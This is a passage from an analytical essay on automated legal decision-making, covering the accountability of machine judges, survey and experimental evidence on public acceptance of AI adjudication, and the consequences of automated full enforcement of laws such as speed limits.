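But a machine's stated reasons are easier to check than a judge's. Suppose the machine's opinion says that a tenant lost because the photographs from the day she moved in show a clean carpet. Someone can remove the photographs and run the case again. If she still loses, the photographs probably didn't decide the case. Nobody can make a human judge decide the same case two hundred times with one fact changed each time. In a rule-based system, the stated reasons rarely differ from the actual ones, because the conditions the program checks, such as an income below £1,500, are the reasons.

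### Who answers for the decision?

Tasioulas thinks that even if the reasons given for a machine's ruling are genuine, the ruling lacks the accountability a human judge provides. A human judge commits herself to applying the law and to her ruling as the one it requires, so the parties and the public can call her to account for that commitment. A machine makes no such commitment, so there is nobody to call to account in the same way. Tasioulas thinks a litigant can value having had an answerable judge even while believing that the judge got the case badly wrong.

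One reply is that people designed the system and put it in charge, and they can answer for it. Tasioulas accepts this but considers it a different kind of responsibility. A minister who answers for software that decides 200,000 cases a year has not considered any of them. Yet this kind of responsibility sometimes does more good, because a minister who has to explain a fault in the software can have it corrected for everybody, while reversing one judge's decision may help only one litigant.

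Judges and jurors are also less answerable than the ideal suggests. The Nevada judge, for instance, was immune from the lawsuit against her, and jurors deliberate in secret and don't have to explain themselves. But a judge signs her rulings, a higher court can reverse them, and a disciplinary body can investigate her. A court that used machines could name an official responsible for each decision, but this would mean little if the official had not read the case file.

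Unlike machines, jurors live under the law they apply. Tasioulas describes a relationship of reciprocity, in which citizens use their reason to follow the law, officials use theirs to apply it, and each side can recognise that the other is doing so. This does not depend on anyone giving reasons, so the example of the jury, which gives none, supports the idea. A machine cannot take part in this relationship, at least if Tasioulas is right that it cannot weigh for itself whether to commit to the law.

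### Avery's "hard" problem

Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether law shaped by machines can keep the standing of law made by people. He borrows his terms from the philosopher David Chalmers, who separated the "easy" problems of explaining what the brain does from the "hard" problem of why there is any experience. Avery calls bias and secrecy easy problems because people can describe what a solution would look like. His hard problem would remain even if a machine reproduced human legal reasoning perfectly.

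Avery collects two kinds of argument that the problem is real. One is that law gets its authority from people arguing and deciding together, which a machine's output bypasses. He traces this idea from Aristotle to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Gentile (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power* that judicial power requires participation and the chance to contest decisions, so automation cannot fully solve the courts' problems.

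In Avery's example, a woman contests a fine in small-claims court, and an AI applies the rules perfectly to her statement and returns a written decision. Avery thinks the court had also promised her that a responsible person would listen, interpret her arguments and stand behind the answer. Many hearings already fall short of this, but a court that leaves the decision to an AI cannot even promise it.

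The other arguments concern the judge's own point of view. They hold that legal judgment sometimes requires moral judgment, and that moral judgment requires someone who can treat a reason as her own, accept blame and change her mind when persuaded. On this view, a machine only manipulates symbols, so its output only imitates a judgment.

The last premise is disputed. Avery himself cites Daniel Dennett, who thought human consciousness might be a kind of illusion produced by the brain. Avery replies that people at least live inside the illusion and take responsibility, while AI systems, in his experience, do not claim to. This is a weak distinction, since chatbots often apologise and accept blame. A better question is whether accepting blame has any consequences for the machine.

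Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, whoever passes judgment under the law should also be subject to it. Their argument doesn't depend on consciousness. A machine cannot go to prison or lose its home. An arbitrator from Zurich who applies English law to a contract won't live under that law either, but the parties chose her.

Legal positivists hold that a rule is valid law if it comes from a recognised source. They can therefore answer Avery that if parliament authorises a machine to decide and the machine follows the authorised procedure, its decision is law. Avery responds that this settles whether the decision is legally valid, but not how law secures legitimacy in the eyes of the people it governs. Here Avery shifts from normative to perceived legitimacy, and does so more than once in the argument.

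The clearest instance is Avery's thought experiment about two identical apples. One looks like food to you and the other doesn't. Without some other explanation, Avery suggests, a reasonable observer might conclude that the second is not an apple. In his own experiments, people gave an identical court ruling less moral authority when they learned that AI had researched and drafted it. But here there is another explanation, because the experimenter told them who wrote the ruling, and a discouraging label doesn't stop an apple from being an apple. Avery also acknowledges that the studies are few and rely mainly on surveys with modest samples.

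Law may be like a banknote, which works as money only because people accept it. If so, public reactions matter a great deal, since a court whose rulings everybody ignored would soon have no authority. But then Avery's problem is no longer hard in his sense, because everyone can say what would solve it. People would have to come to accept machines' rulings, as they came to accept paper money.

### A parking fine, a small claim and a prison sentence

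A camera records a car on a double yellow line for eleven minutes, and software issues a £70 fine. The objections barely apply to this decision. A human traffic warden would not have held a hearing either, and the driver can check the reasons for the fine, which are the time, the place and the tariff. Elected councillors can answer for the tariff and the decision to use cameras. Hasday's formula also supports using the machine, since most such cases are determinate.

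If the driver says that a fallen branch hid the lines, however, someone has to decide whether to believe her, which puts her in the position of Avery's litigant. A mistake would cost her £70, so she may prefer a quick and accurate answer to an attentive one. But she needs a decision-maker that can take the branch into account, which a program can't do if its only data are times and places.

The tenant's deposit is a harder case. She and her landlord disagree about the facts, and each has a story that deserves a hearing. Answerability matters somewhat here, but so do cost and delay. If a judge could hear her next month, she would lose something real by having a machine decide instead. If the wait is two years and she would rather give up, a decision from a machine that had done well in Volokh's fact-finding test could be an improvement. Consent would remove much of the remaining objection,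 but only if both sides could still have a judge within a reasonable time, because otherwise they would not have much of a choice.

The objections are strongest for prison sentences. The defendant has not consented, and the state is condemning him as well as locking him up. Tasioulas cites the philosopher Antony Duff, who thinks a criminal trial should call a person to account as well as find out whether he is guilty. If Duff is right, a machine could reach the correct verdict without fulfilling the trial's whole purpose, because no member of the community would have called the defendant to account. Accuracy is also hardest to prove in sentencing, since no later evidence will show that the right sentence was four years rather than five.

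The best argument for letting machines pass sentence is consistency. If two men with the same record commit the same offence, and one judge gives the first man four years while another gives the second six, the second man spends two more years in prison because of which judge he happened to get. It may not comfort him much that his judge can be held to account. But a court can reduce such differences without letting a machine pass sentence. Software could show the judge, before she decides, that similar offenders received about four years, and she would then have to justify the extra two or drop them.

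## Do people accept a machine's decision as fair?

Courts and agencies depend on people complying voluntarily, because no country has enough bailiffs and police to enforce every judgment. The American psychologist Tom Tyler found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. If people think machine judges are unfair, a state that uses them to save money might lose some of the savings to unpaid fines and ignored orders.

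*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews the research on this idea, known as procedural justice theory. Two of its findings matter most for machines. First, people think a procedure is fairer if they have had a voice, meaning a chance to put their side. They value this partly because it may change the result, but they also value it when it probably won't, because a court that listens treats them as people who count. But the hearing has to feel real, and a sham can do more harm than good. Second, people want an explanation, especially when they lose, and it has to seem sincere and specific.

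A machine can record testimony and print reasons, but it is unclear whether people would feel heard by it. Experiments from the 1990s suggest that they might, because people carry social habits over to computers. For example, they rated a computer more kindly when the request for a rating came from that computer than when it came from a person. Such reactions are relevant only to whether people see a machine's decisions as legitimate, not to whether the decisions are legitimate.

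### A hearing before an algorithm

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas by asking people to judge short invented stories. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender, race and politics. Each read one story in which a man called John Smith was denied a refund for a smudged $2,500 camera, bail on a marijuana charge, or a lighter sentence for a bank robbery during which a teller died of a heart attack.

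The researchers varied at random whether a human or an algorithm decided and whether John had a hearing. At the algorithm's hearing, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. They also varied whether the decision was interpretable, meaning anyone could follow it through a flowchart and see how much each factor counted.

Readers rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Those who read about an algorithm gave ratings 0.47 points lower on average than those who read about a human judge, which the researchers call the human-AI fairness gap. A hearing and an interpretable decision each added about 0.3 points. In a second experiment in March 2021, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points and each improvement added 0.29. Neither gain was reliably smaller for the algorithm than for the human judge.

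An algorithm that offered a hearing and clear reasons seemed roughly as fair as a human judge who offered neither, so Chen and colleagues suggest that courts could offset the gap with better procedure. This is realistic where human officials now offer little, as in a benefits office that decides on paper and explains almost nothing. But it compares a good machine procedure with a poor human one. A human judge who also held a hearing and gave clear reasons would still seem fairer than the algorithm, by about as much as before.

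The kind of case affected scores more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. In the first experiment, a human arbitrator in the camera dispute averaged 3.6, while an algorithm deciding bail averaged 4.2. Chen and colleagues suspect that people distrust private arbitration, which companies often impose on customers in the small print.

The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect a particular belief explains, to find out why readers thought the algorithm less fair. In the bail experiment, doubts about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and doubts about thoroughness for 27%. The belief that the algorithm had not understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and the sense that he had no chance to speak for only 2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap might close or reverse as people learn that machines are accurate.

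That may be too optimistic. Participants rated fairness before accuracy, so some may have given the algorithm a low accuracy rating to be consistent with their low fairness rating. They had also read that the algorithm predicted "to a very high degree of accuracy", the same wording used for human judges, but still rated it as less accurate. People might also doubt a court's algorithm even if the court published excellent test results.

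### Which part of the job, and which disputes

The algorithm in those stories did all of the judging, but most courts that use AI use it for only part of the work. In *Algorithms in the court*, Barysė and Sarel (2023) divided judging into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. In 2021 they asked 269 Lithuanians which of five levels of automation at each stage, from none to full, would best ensure a fair verdict.

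For gathering information, 40% of respondents chose the middle level of automation, at which the computer collects material and highlights what is relevant. About half as many chose that level at each of the other three stages, where the most common answer was a low level. Even a low level leaves the computer substantial work. At the analysis stage, for example, it makes predictions and a person interprets them. Legal professionals, who made up a fifth of the sample, differed from other respondents only at the last stage, where they wanted less automation.

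The respondents were recruited through a legal news site, Facebook groups, personal contacts and a university for older people, so they are not a representative sample of Lithuanians. They were most comfortable with a computer that highlights relevant information, but the new Québec guidelines tell judges not to let AI decide what is relevant. The public may see highlighting as clerical help, while the judges who wrote the guidelines know how much it can affect the outcome of a case.

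Barysė and Sarel also cite a vignette study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach on policing, school admissions and refugees. Participants considered fully automated decisions the least fair, but they considered purely human ones somewhat unfair too. They preferred decisions made by humans and machines together, with humans doing a lot of the work.

How strongly people prefer a human decision-maker also depends on the dispute. Fujita and Watamura (2026), in *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, showed 1,384 Japanese adults one-sentence descriptions of 46 disputes and asked who should decide each one. The scale ran from 1 (definitely AI) to 4 (definitely a human), with 2.5 as the neutral point. The ratings fell into two groups, and people leaned towards a human in both. Disputes about rules and institutions, such as patent infringement, data leaks and misleading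 advertising, averaged 2.65. Disputes about relationships and personal harm, such as divorce, child abuse and murder, averaged 2.89. Respondents leaned slightly towards AI in only two disputes, a crash between drivers who had run a red light and an online scam.

Fujita and Watamura report a large standardised difference of 0.84, but this figure mainly reflects how consistently individuals made the distinction. Measured against the ordinary spread of ratings, the difference of 0.24 points is only about 0.4 standard deviations. The two sets of ratings were also closely correlated, at 0.8, so someone who wanted a human for a divorce usually wanted one for a patent case too. The researchers excluded 31% of respondents for failing attention checks, and with everyone included the effect fell from 0.84 to 0.69.

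A second study, with 596 people, varied how emotional each dispute was and how typical it was of its kind. Both changed people's answers, though the effects depended on gender and on how trusting people were. The best predictor of acceptance was what a person expected AI to be able to do, which accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

### What people will trade for speed or money

A modest saving can be enough to overturn a preference for human judges. In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch surveyed 3,971 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each person imagined one of four decisions, about a coffee-shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. In the traffic case, the driver had rolled slowly through a stop sign and contested the ticket, and the court would decide from written documents. The researchers randomly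 assigned each person a human or an algorithm as the decision-maker, described the differences between the two, and offered a chance to switch.

When the human and the algorithm were otherwise equal and their error rates were unknown, 65% of respondents chose the human. That majority shrank quickly when the algorithm had an advantage. Cost had an even stronger effect than accuracy, and speed mattered too. People also tended to stay with whichever decision-maker the survey had given them. A government that made the machine the default in its courts could therefore expect many people to keep it, whatever they would have chosen without a default.

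The effect of cost is harder to interpret. In the traffic case, the algorithm would impose a fine of $200 and the human judge a fine of $300. Someone who chooses the algorithm may think it less fair but prefer to keep the $100. The result shows what people will tolerate, which is useful for predicting behaviour but is weaker evidence of legitimacy.

Wrongful rejections are a more serious drawback. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, asked people in the United States and Britain to choose between slow officials and a faster AI that wrongly rejected more benefit claims. Their first study had 987 participants, representative of the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. Officials took eight weeks, while the AI was one to six weeks faster but made 5% to 30% more wrongful rejections. Participants marked their preference on a scale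 from 0 (definitely an official) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, they would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved.

In the British study of 1,462 people, participants valued about 5 points of accuracy as much as getting a decision a week sooner. When the AI was as fast and accurate as officials, the average preference was 45.4, slightly on the human side. Like the Americans in the traffic survey, the British participants had a mild preference for humans that practical advantages could outweigh.

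### The people who depend on the decision

Averages like these hide the fact that people receiving welfare benefits were less willing to let the AI decide than people who were not, by 5.9 points on a 100-point scale in the American study and 5.7 in the British one. The gap is small, but it appeared in all 56 combinations of speed and accuracy that Dong and colleagues tested in the two countries.

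In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants, who need the money, gave speed only about half as much weight as other people did, but cared about accuracy almost as much. The researchers suggest that claimants have priorities that others do not recognise. A wrongful refusal may leave a claimant unable to pay the rent, and even a quick correction may come too late.

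When people not on benefits were asked to answer as a claimant would, they overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 6.4 points in the first study. In Britain the researchers paid 3p for each answer close to the other group's average, and the error was still 4.2 points. Claimants were better at predicting the majority's views, perhaps because they hear them more often. A ministry that consulted the general public about automating benefits, or relied on officials to imagine how claimants feel, would therefore get a misleading picture of what claimants want.

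The British study also tested whether a right of appeal would make the AI more acceptable. Half the participants learned that claimants could appeal to a human official if they thought the AI had wrongly refused them. They believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on whether they wanted the AI to decide. The Max Planck Society's press release about the research, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), describes only a slight increase in trust. Perhaps people see the effort of an appeal as part of the harm of a bad decision, although the researchers did not ask them about this.

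In both groups, the more people disliked a proposed AI system, the more they expected to lose trust in a government that used it. People gave these two answers one after the other, and a correlation between them cannot establish how much trust a government would lose by using a real system.

Enforcement has received less attention than adjudication in this research. An Australian national survey, *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services*, described an algorithm that identified groups at high risk of welfare overpayment, so officials checked them twice as often. It found more debts, saved money and spared other people some checks, but also led to extra checks on people who had done nothing wrong. Only 38.9% of respondents supported it, even though the algorithm only chose whom to check and did not issue debts. A similar problem later arose in practice in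 Amsterdam. According to the Max Planck Society, the city's Smart Check program flagged immigrants, women and parents disproportionately often, and the city suspended it in 2025.

### Choosing a punisher for real money

Economists have tested similar choices in games where people can lose money. *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025) used a public-goods game, in which a group does best if everyone contributes but each member is tempted to hold back. In each of 20 rounds, four players received 200 points and decided how many to put into a shared project. Each point in the project paid half a point to every player. A fifth participant, the observer, contributed nothing and handed out punishments. One randomly drawn round determined everyone's pay, and 200 points were worth €7.40.

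Anyone who contributed fewer than 200 points had to lose some as a penalty, and chose whether the computer or the observer would impose it. The experiment had three versions:

- In one, a known table fixed the penalty. A player who contributed 100 points lost 95, whoever did the punishing.
- In another, there were two known tables, and the same player would lose either 95 points or 150. The computer picked a table at random, while the observer could choose.
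- In the last, players did not know how large the penalty would be.

Rule-breakers preferred the computer when the penalty was uncertain and their violation was large. A player who has contributed almost nothing may expect an observer to be angry, but expect the computer to treat the case like any other. The kind of person who broke the rule may also matter. Across 1,761 decisions, players who liked taking risks were more likely to hold back contributions. When the table of penalties was known, holding back never increased a player's earnings, so the rule-breakers were either an unusual group or had not calculated their earnings.

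Afterwards, players rated the fairness of their own punishment. They rated punishments from the computer and the observer similarly, except when the observer could have chosen the harsher table but picked the milder one. Players considered that penalty fairer than the same mild penalty from the computer. They seem to have valued mercy, which requires someone who could have been harsher. However, players chose their punisher each time they broke the rule, so the ratings may partly reflect which one they already preferred.

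An online experiment in *Ruled by Robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) found an even broader preference for machines, with over 60% of participants preferring an algorithm to a human for decisions about redistribution. Worries about human bias did not explain the choice, although the researchers had expected people to want an impartial decision-maker.

### Why the results disagree

The stakes explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. Chen and colleagues found that the fairness gap did not differ significantly between a decision about a camera refund and one about up to ten extra years in prison. Bambauer and Risch found a mild shift towards humans as the stakes rose, though they left out criminal sentencing. The two findings are compatible, because the gap in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues also rose with the stakes, from about 0.35 points for the camera to 0.41 for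 bail and 0.56 for the prison sentence. The sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause of that rise.

The Japanese ratings depended more on what a dispute was about than on how much was at stake. Participants were more willing to let AI judge large-scale drug trafficking than a fight in which someone got hurt, although the traffickers would face far longer sentences. The design also made such distinctions easier to find, because each Japanese participant rated 46 cases and could compare them, while each American reader judged only one. People who see a divorce next to a patent dispute may notice a difference they would otherwise miss.

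It also matters which human the machine is compared with. The vignettes about John Smith described experienced and highly accurate judges. In the public-goods game, the human was another participant with no training and possibly a grudge. The game therefore tests whether people would rather be punished by a machine than by a stranger, not whether they would accept a machine in place of a judge.

Much of the remaining disagreement may come from differences in what people have to fear. In the game, the computer had an exact record of each player's contribution, so nobody could be punished by mistake. Players had only the size of the penalty to worry about, and those who had committed a large violation had good reason to avoid human discretion. An honest benefit claimant fears instead that the system will get the facts wrong, and hopes a person would notice. It would make sense for the guilty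 player to choose the machine and the honest claimant to choose the official, even if both held the same opinion of AI.

The same distinction may help explain why accuracy mattered less than cost in Bambauer and Risch's survey but far more than speed in Dong and colleagues' survey. Bambauer and Risch described error rates only as high, low or unknown, and a traffic court's error might favour the driver. Dong and colleagues specified that the errors were wrongful rejections, which never help the applicant.

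The game put participants' money at stake and the surveys did not, but the two also differed in other ways, so the stakes alone cannot explain why the rule-breakers preferred the computer. Participants in the vignette studies lost nothing by giving a careless or high-minded answer. The British study paid people for predicting the other group's views, but the preferences they stated for themselves did not affect their pay. A better test would give the same people the same case twice, once as a story and once with their own money at stake.

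### What a vignette cannot show

Procedural justice theory predicts how people will behave, but these vignette studies measure only their opinions. Chen and colleagues argue that people who see a process as unfair may be less likely to obey it. That is reasonable given Tyler's research, but their participants had no order to obey. We therefore can't tell whether a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale would mean thousands of unpaid fines or none.

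Reading about a hearing is also a poor substitute for having one. Readers learned that John could speak to a computer, and on average they approved, but they did not have to explain a family crisis to one themselves or wonder whether it had recorded their words correctly. Some might have found that humiliating, while others might have been relieved not to face a judge.

Attitudes may have changed since the experiments about John Smith, the Lithuanian survey and the first two welfare studies, which all took place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Participants had to imagine a machine that could follow an argument, whereas many people now talk to one every day. That experience could make a hearing before an AI seem normal, or it could make people more wary because they have seen such systems make mistakes confidently.

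High fairness ratings would not prove that a procedure is fair. A court could hold long hearings that never influenced the algorithm and issue friendly explanations that had nothing to do with its decisions, a danger Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Readers of a vignette could not detect this deception, because they know only what they read in it.

Readers of vignettes also know who made the decision. In practice, people may not know, as with Estonia's automatic payment orders. Debtors who don't know that a computer issued the order cannot think less of the order for that reason, so a lack of complaints about the computer would not show that they accept its role.

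## What changes when every violation can be punished?

Legal writers use the terms "perfect enforcement" and "full enforcement" to mean that the authorities detect and punish every breach of a rule. A camera that fines one driver for stopping on a double yellow line raises few objections, but fining every driver who stops there, every time, would be new, because no police force has ever had enough officers to try it.

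*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that lawmakers wrote many rules on the unstated assumption that enforcement would be costly and officers would be lenient. This is an inference, since legislators rarely record such assumptions, and it fits speeding and jaywalking better than murder, because people want the police to solve every murder. It may be safer to say that nobody had to think about enforcing minor rules every time, because doing so was impossible.

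A speed limit works only if most drivers think it legitimate and keep to it voluntarily, according to *Managing Speed*, an American review by the National Academies. If they don't, attempts to enforce it will swamp the police, prosecutors and courts. The shortage of staff has therefore protected drivers from unreasonable limits, and automation removes that protection.

Automation also tends to spread from one stage of enforcement to the next. *The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) reports that number-plate readers produce so many alerts that police officers often switch them off. An agency in that position can ignore most of the violations it detects or let software issue the penalties as well.

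### What certain detection does to a fine

Economists measure the burden of a penalty by its expected cost, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a town fines speeding drivers £200 and catches 5% of violations:

*0.05 × £200 = £10*

Each violation costs a driver £10 on average. If new cameras catch every violation and the fine stays at £200, the average cost rises twentyfold, although nobody has voted to make the law stricter. To keep the average cost at £10, the town would have to cut the fine to £10, or to £20 if the cameras caught only half of all violations.

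Many drivers would slow down to avoid paying fines. The extra cost would fall mainly on people who can't easily stop breaking the rule, such as a courier who parks on double yellow lines because the street has no loading bay. Even without full enforcement, fines cause a lot of debt. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2023), a report by the US campaign group Fines and Fees Justice Center, says that nearly 25 million American motorists are cited for traffic violations each year, and that 86% of people with court-related debt blame traffic tickets for at least part of it.

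Cutting the fine would not be enough where the penalty isn't only money. A British driver usually gets at least three penalty points for speeding and can lose her licence if she collects twelve within three years. With a 5% chance of detection, it takes 80 violations on average to be caught four times, but with certain detection it takes only four, which a careless driver could commit in a morning.

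A small, certain fine has advantages over a large, unlikely one. If 100 drivers each speed once, under the old system five of them pay £200 and the rest pay nothing. Fining every driver £10 raises the same £1,000 and treats them all alike. Criminologists have also generally found that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, so the smaller fine may deter speeding better. But somebody has to lower the fine, and a town that leaves it at £200 will collect more money, at least until drivers slow down.

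### One speed limit, 52 programs

In 2013 Lisa Shay of West Point, the US military academy, published an experiment with Hartzog, Conti and John Nelson on how programmers would turn a speed limit into code. They asked 52 programmers, each working alone, to write software that would detect speeding and issue mock tickets, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics. The programmers were third-year computer science students at the academy and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They all used the same recorded speeds from a Toyota Prius on a commute and the same speed limits for the route.

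One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. A third worked from a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. The drive lasted 66 minutes, and the car never exceeded the 55 mph limit by more than 10 mph. Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, reports that the first group issued 498 tickets and the second issued one. These are presumably averages, since individual programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit. At £200 a ticket, 498 tickets would cost the driver almost £100,000 for a single commute.

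The different instructions explain part of this gap, but the programmers also had to settle questions that hardly mattered when an officer with a speed gun measured a car once as it passed. With a reading every second, they had to decide whether ten minutes above the limit counted as one offence, six hundred, or something in between. The program also needed a margin for error, because hills pushed the Prius over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it.

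Automation therefore moves discretion from the officer to whoever writes the program, and a single choice affects every driver. Hartzog told Ars Technica that designers have to predict the circumstances, whereas officers and courts can judge them afterwards. Students without legal training are an extreme case, and no city would use a program that issues a ticket every eight seconds. An authority can also make these choices openly. British police guidance, for example, generally suggests penalties from 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone.

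Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that all but one of the students said they would not drive on roads policed by their own programs. The other student said she would, on the condition that she could write in a secret exemption for herself.

### Equal treatment and mercy

When officers decide whom to stop and whom to forgive, an apologetic driver in an expensive car may get a warning where somebody else gets a fine. A camera that photographs every speeding car prevents this kind of favouritism. Hartzog and colleagues, who criticise full enforcement, accept that consistent decisions can reduce the effects of bias. Sending a fine by post also avoids a roadside stop, which in the United States can lead to a search of the car or violence.

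Partial automation can still be unequal. If a city puts most of its cameras in poor districts, people who live there will pay more fines, even though each camera treats every car the same way. Covering all roads would solve this problem, so in this respect full enforcement is fairer than partial enforcement. But a £200 fine would still take a week's food money from some drivers and barely affect others.

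Leniency also puts other people at risk, which its defenders tend to overlook. If an officer forgives a driver for doing 40 mph past a school, the children who cross there are less safe.

The strongest objections concern drivers who have a good excuse. Many offences allow a defence of necessity, for people who broke the law to prevent something worse. Hartzog and colleagues give the examples of speeding to get someone to hospital and swerving to avoid an obstacle in the road. If a passenger is having a heart attack, an officer might see this and wave the driver on. A camera does not record the heart attack, so the driver can explain it only after she has been fined.

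Automated enforcement also multiplies mistakes, whereas a police officer who misreads a parking sign repeats the error only a few times before someone complains. *Guilty Until Proven Innocent*, in Criminal Legal News, reports that AI cameras on two New York bus routes wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles for blocking bus lanes, including more than 870 that were legally parked. The transport authority blamed programming and mapping errors, cancelled the tickets and promised refunds.

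Programmers can write some leniency into the software, such as a warning for a first offence. But once drivers know how far over the speed limit they can go without being punished, they can treat that margin as part of the limit and drive at 34 mph in a 30 mph zone. Automatic leniency also isn't quite the same as mercy. In the public-goods game in the previous section, players thought a mild punishment was fairer when it came from a person who could have chosen a harsher one.

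Hartzog and colleagues propose that a government that automates one part of enforcement should deliberately keep another part slow and human. If cameras detect the violations, for example, people should review them before any fine goes out. This would preserve judgement in individual cases. Inefficiency for its own sake would be much harder to defend, since a shortage of staff is as likely to spare someone racing a friend as someone driving to hospital.

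### Did people change the law by breaking it in private?

Custers argues that full enforcement would also impede the development of the law. He compares lawbreaking to genetic variation. Natural selection works on small changes in DNA, and breaches of the law can similarly reveal that a rule is no longer fair. Brownsword and Harel also suggest, in *Law, liberty and technology*, that we may learn from frequent violations that a ban is too burdensome.

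The idea that undetected violations help to get bad laws repealed seems most plausible for laws on private conduct, such as bans on contraception or on sex between men. People broke these laws at home for generations, usually unseen. They could find out for themselves that the conduct did no harm, and friends who learned about it could change their minds. If the police had detected every breach, few people might have been left to argue for repeal.

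Comparing law to evolution does not show that this happened. Lawbreaking is not random, as mutation is, since most people who speed or cheat on their taxes are doing what suits them. Legislatures can also debate and change a law before anyone breaks it. Evidence has to come from history, and it is mixed.

In England and Wales, sex between men was a crime until 1967. A series of well-publicised prosecutions in the early 1950s helped start the reform by contributing to the government's decision to set up the Wolfenden Committee, which recommended legalising private acts between consenting adults. One witness, the journalist Peter Wildeblood, had gone to prison for the offence and could describe what the law did to people who were convicted. Two others, an eye surgeon and a museum director, were gay men who testified under pseudonyms. They could speak as respected professionals because nobody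 had prosecuted them.

A Connecticut ban on using contraceptives lasted from 1879 to 1965, partly because the state hardly ever enforced it and decades of private disobedience had made it easy to ignore. In 1961 the US Supreme Court declined to rule on the ban because it was so rarely enforced. Later that year, the police arrested Estelle Griswold and Lee Buxton for openly running a birth control clinic in New Haven, and it was their case that led the Court to strike down the law.

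Strict enforcement might therefore speed up the repeal of bad laws. President Ulysses Grant said in 1869 that he knew no better way to get rid of them. Automated enforcement does provoke people to act, but they may oppose the machine rather than the law. Hartzog and colleagues report that activists in Arlington, Texas, collected more than 11,000 signatures against red-light cameras. In 2015, 59% of voters supported a ban on the cameras, which were removed, though running a red light remained illegal.

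Comparing countries would not easily settle the matter, because police often stop enforcing laws that the public no longer cares about. Weak enforcement may then be a result of changing opinion rather than a cause of it. The history suggests that reform needs both visible cases of injustice and people who are free to campaign. Full enforcement would produce plenty of such cases but might leave few people free to campaign, especially if the penalty were prison.

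Private conduct may not stay hidden for long. *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement*, an American law review article, warns that new technology can detect contraband in a bedroom drawer without anyone opening it. It argues that under existing law the government could use such technology to punish every offence without violating the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. If so, limits on searches would no longer protect the unseen lawbreaking that the argument about repeal depends on.

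### Punishing a breach or making it impossible

Civil disobedience, in which people break a law openly to protest against it, does not depend on escaping detection. When Rosa Parks refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger in Alabama in 1955, the police arrested her, and the arrest set off a boycott of the city's buses. Guaranteed punishment would not have prevented her protest, but a bus that physically kept her out of the seat would have. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2010) illustrates this problem with her case and that of the writer Henry David Thoreau, who went to jail for refusing to pay a tax. If the state had deducted the tax from his pay automatically, he could not have refused.

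Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, compares two ways of slowing a car. A driver can still cross a speed bump too fast if she is prepared to damage her car. A device that automatically keeps the car to the speed limit takes that decision away from her. Brownsword and Harel give the example of a supermarket trolley that can't be taken out of the car park. The trolley's design replaces the rule against taking it, so a shopper who leaves it behind is no longer obeying a rule.

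Making a rule impossible to break can also protect it from challenge. Nobody is prosecuted, so no court hears a defendant argue that the rule is unlawful or should not apply to her. Custers describes a similar effect in private contracts, where someone signing on paper can cross out an unfair clause and see whether the other side objects, but cannot do so on a website that requires a ticked box before it shows the next page.

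Günther objects more broadly to two ideals behind such technology. Perfect law would tell each person exactly what to do in every situation, and perfect compliance would leave no chance of doing anything else. His example of perfect law comes from the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, who imagined software that sets a speed limit of 51.2 mph for one driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. The limit might be different a few minutes later, or for the driver behind. Casey and Niblett call such an instruction a microdirective.

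Microdirectives could be safer and fairer than a single limit for everyone, since a tired beginner in the rain should drive more slowly than an expert in sunshine. Günther's most convincing point is that citizens would no longer know which rules applied to other people, and solidarity between them would break down. Drivers who all face a 30 mph limit on an empty road can agree that it is absurd and campaign against it, but if each has a different limit that changes by the minute, they have no common rule to complain about. Publishing the formula would help, but only if ordinary people could understand it.

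Günther also fears that people who never have to decide whether to follow a rule will lose the ability to judge rules, and so be less able to criticise bad laws. He quotes Mulligan's warning in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law* (2008) that perfect enforcement would make it harder for society to gain the momentum to change unjust laws. Günther offers no evidence that this loss of judgement occurs. A driver whose car cannot speed still has to decide whether to let someone merge and whether to tell her insurer the truth. The danger would be greater if devices took over most such decisions. Günther says the question is one of degree, and he sees no strong objection to a device that stops a drunk driver from starting a car.

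The post from Stanford raises the question of whether we would decline to make murder impossible if we could. Almost nobody would, because the victims' lives matter far more than preserving a chance to disobey. But a policy of making breaches impossible where a law is clearly just, and only punishing them where people disagree about it, would rely on officials to decide which laws are clearly just. The officials who wrote Alabama's segregation laws thought those laws were just.

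For rules such as speed limits, a device with an override avoids much of the problem. New cars sold in the European Union since July 2024 must have a system that warns drivers or slows the car when they exceed the limit. Drivers can override it by pressing the accelerator, so someone rushing a passenger to hospital can still speed, and explain why afterwards if a camera records her.

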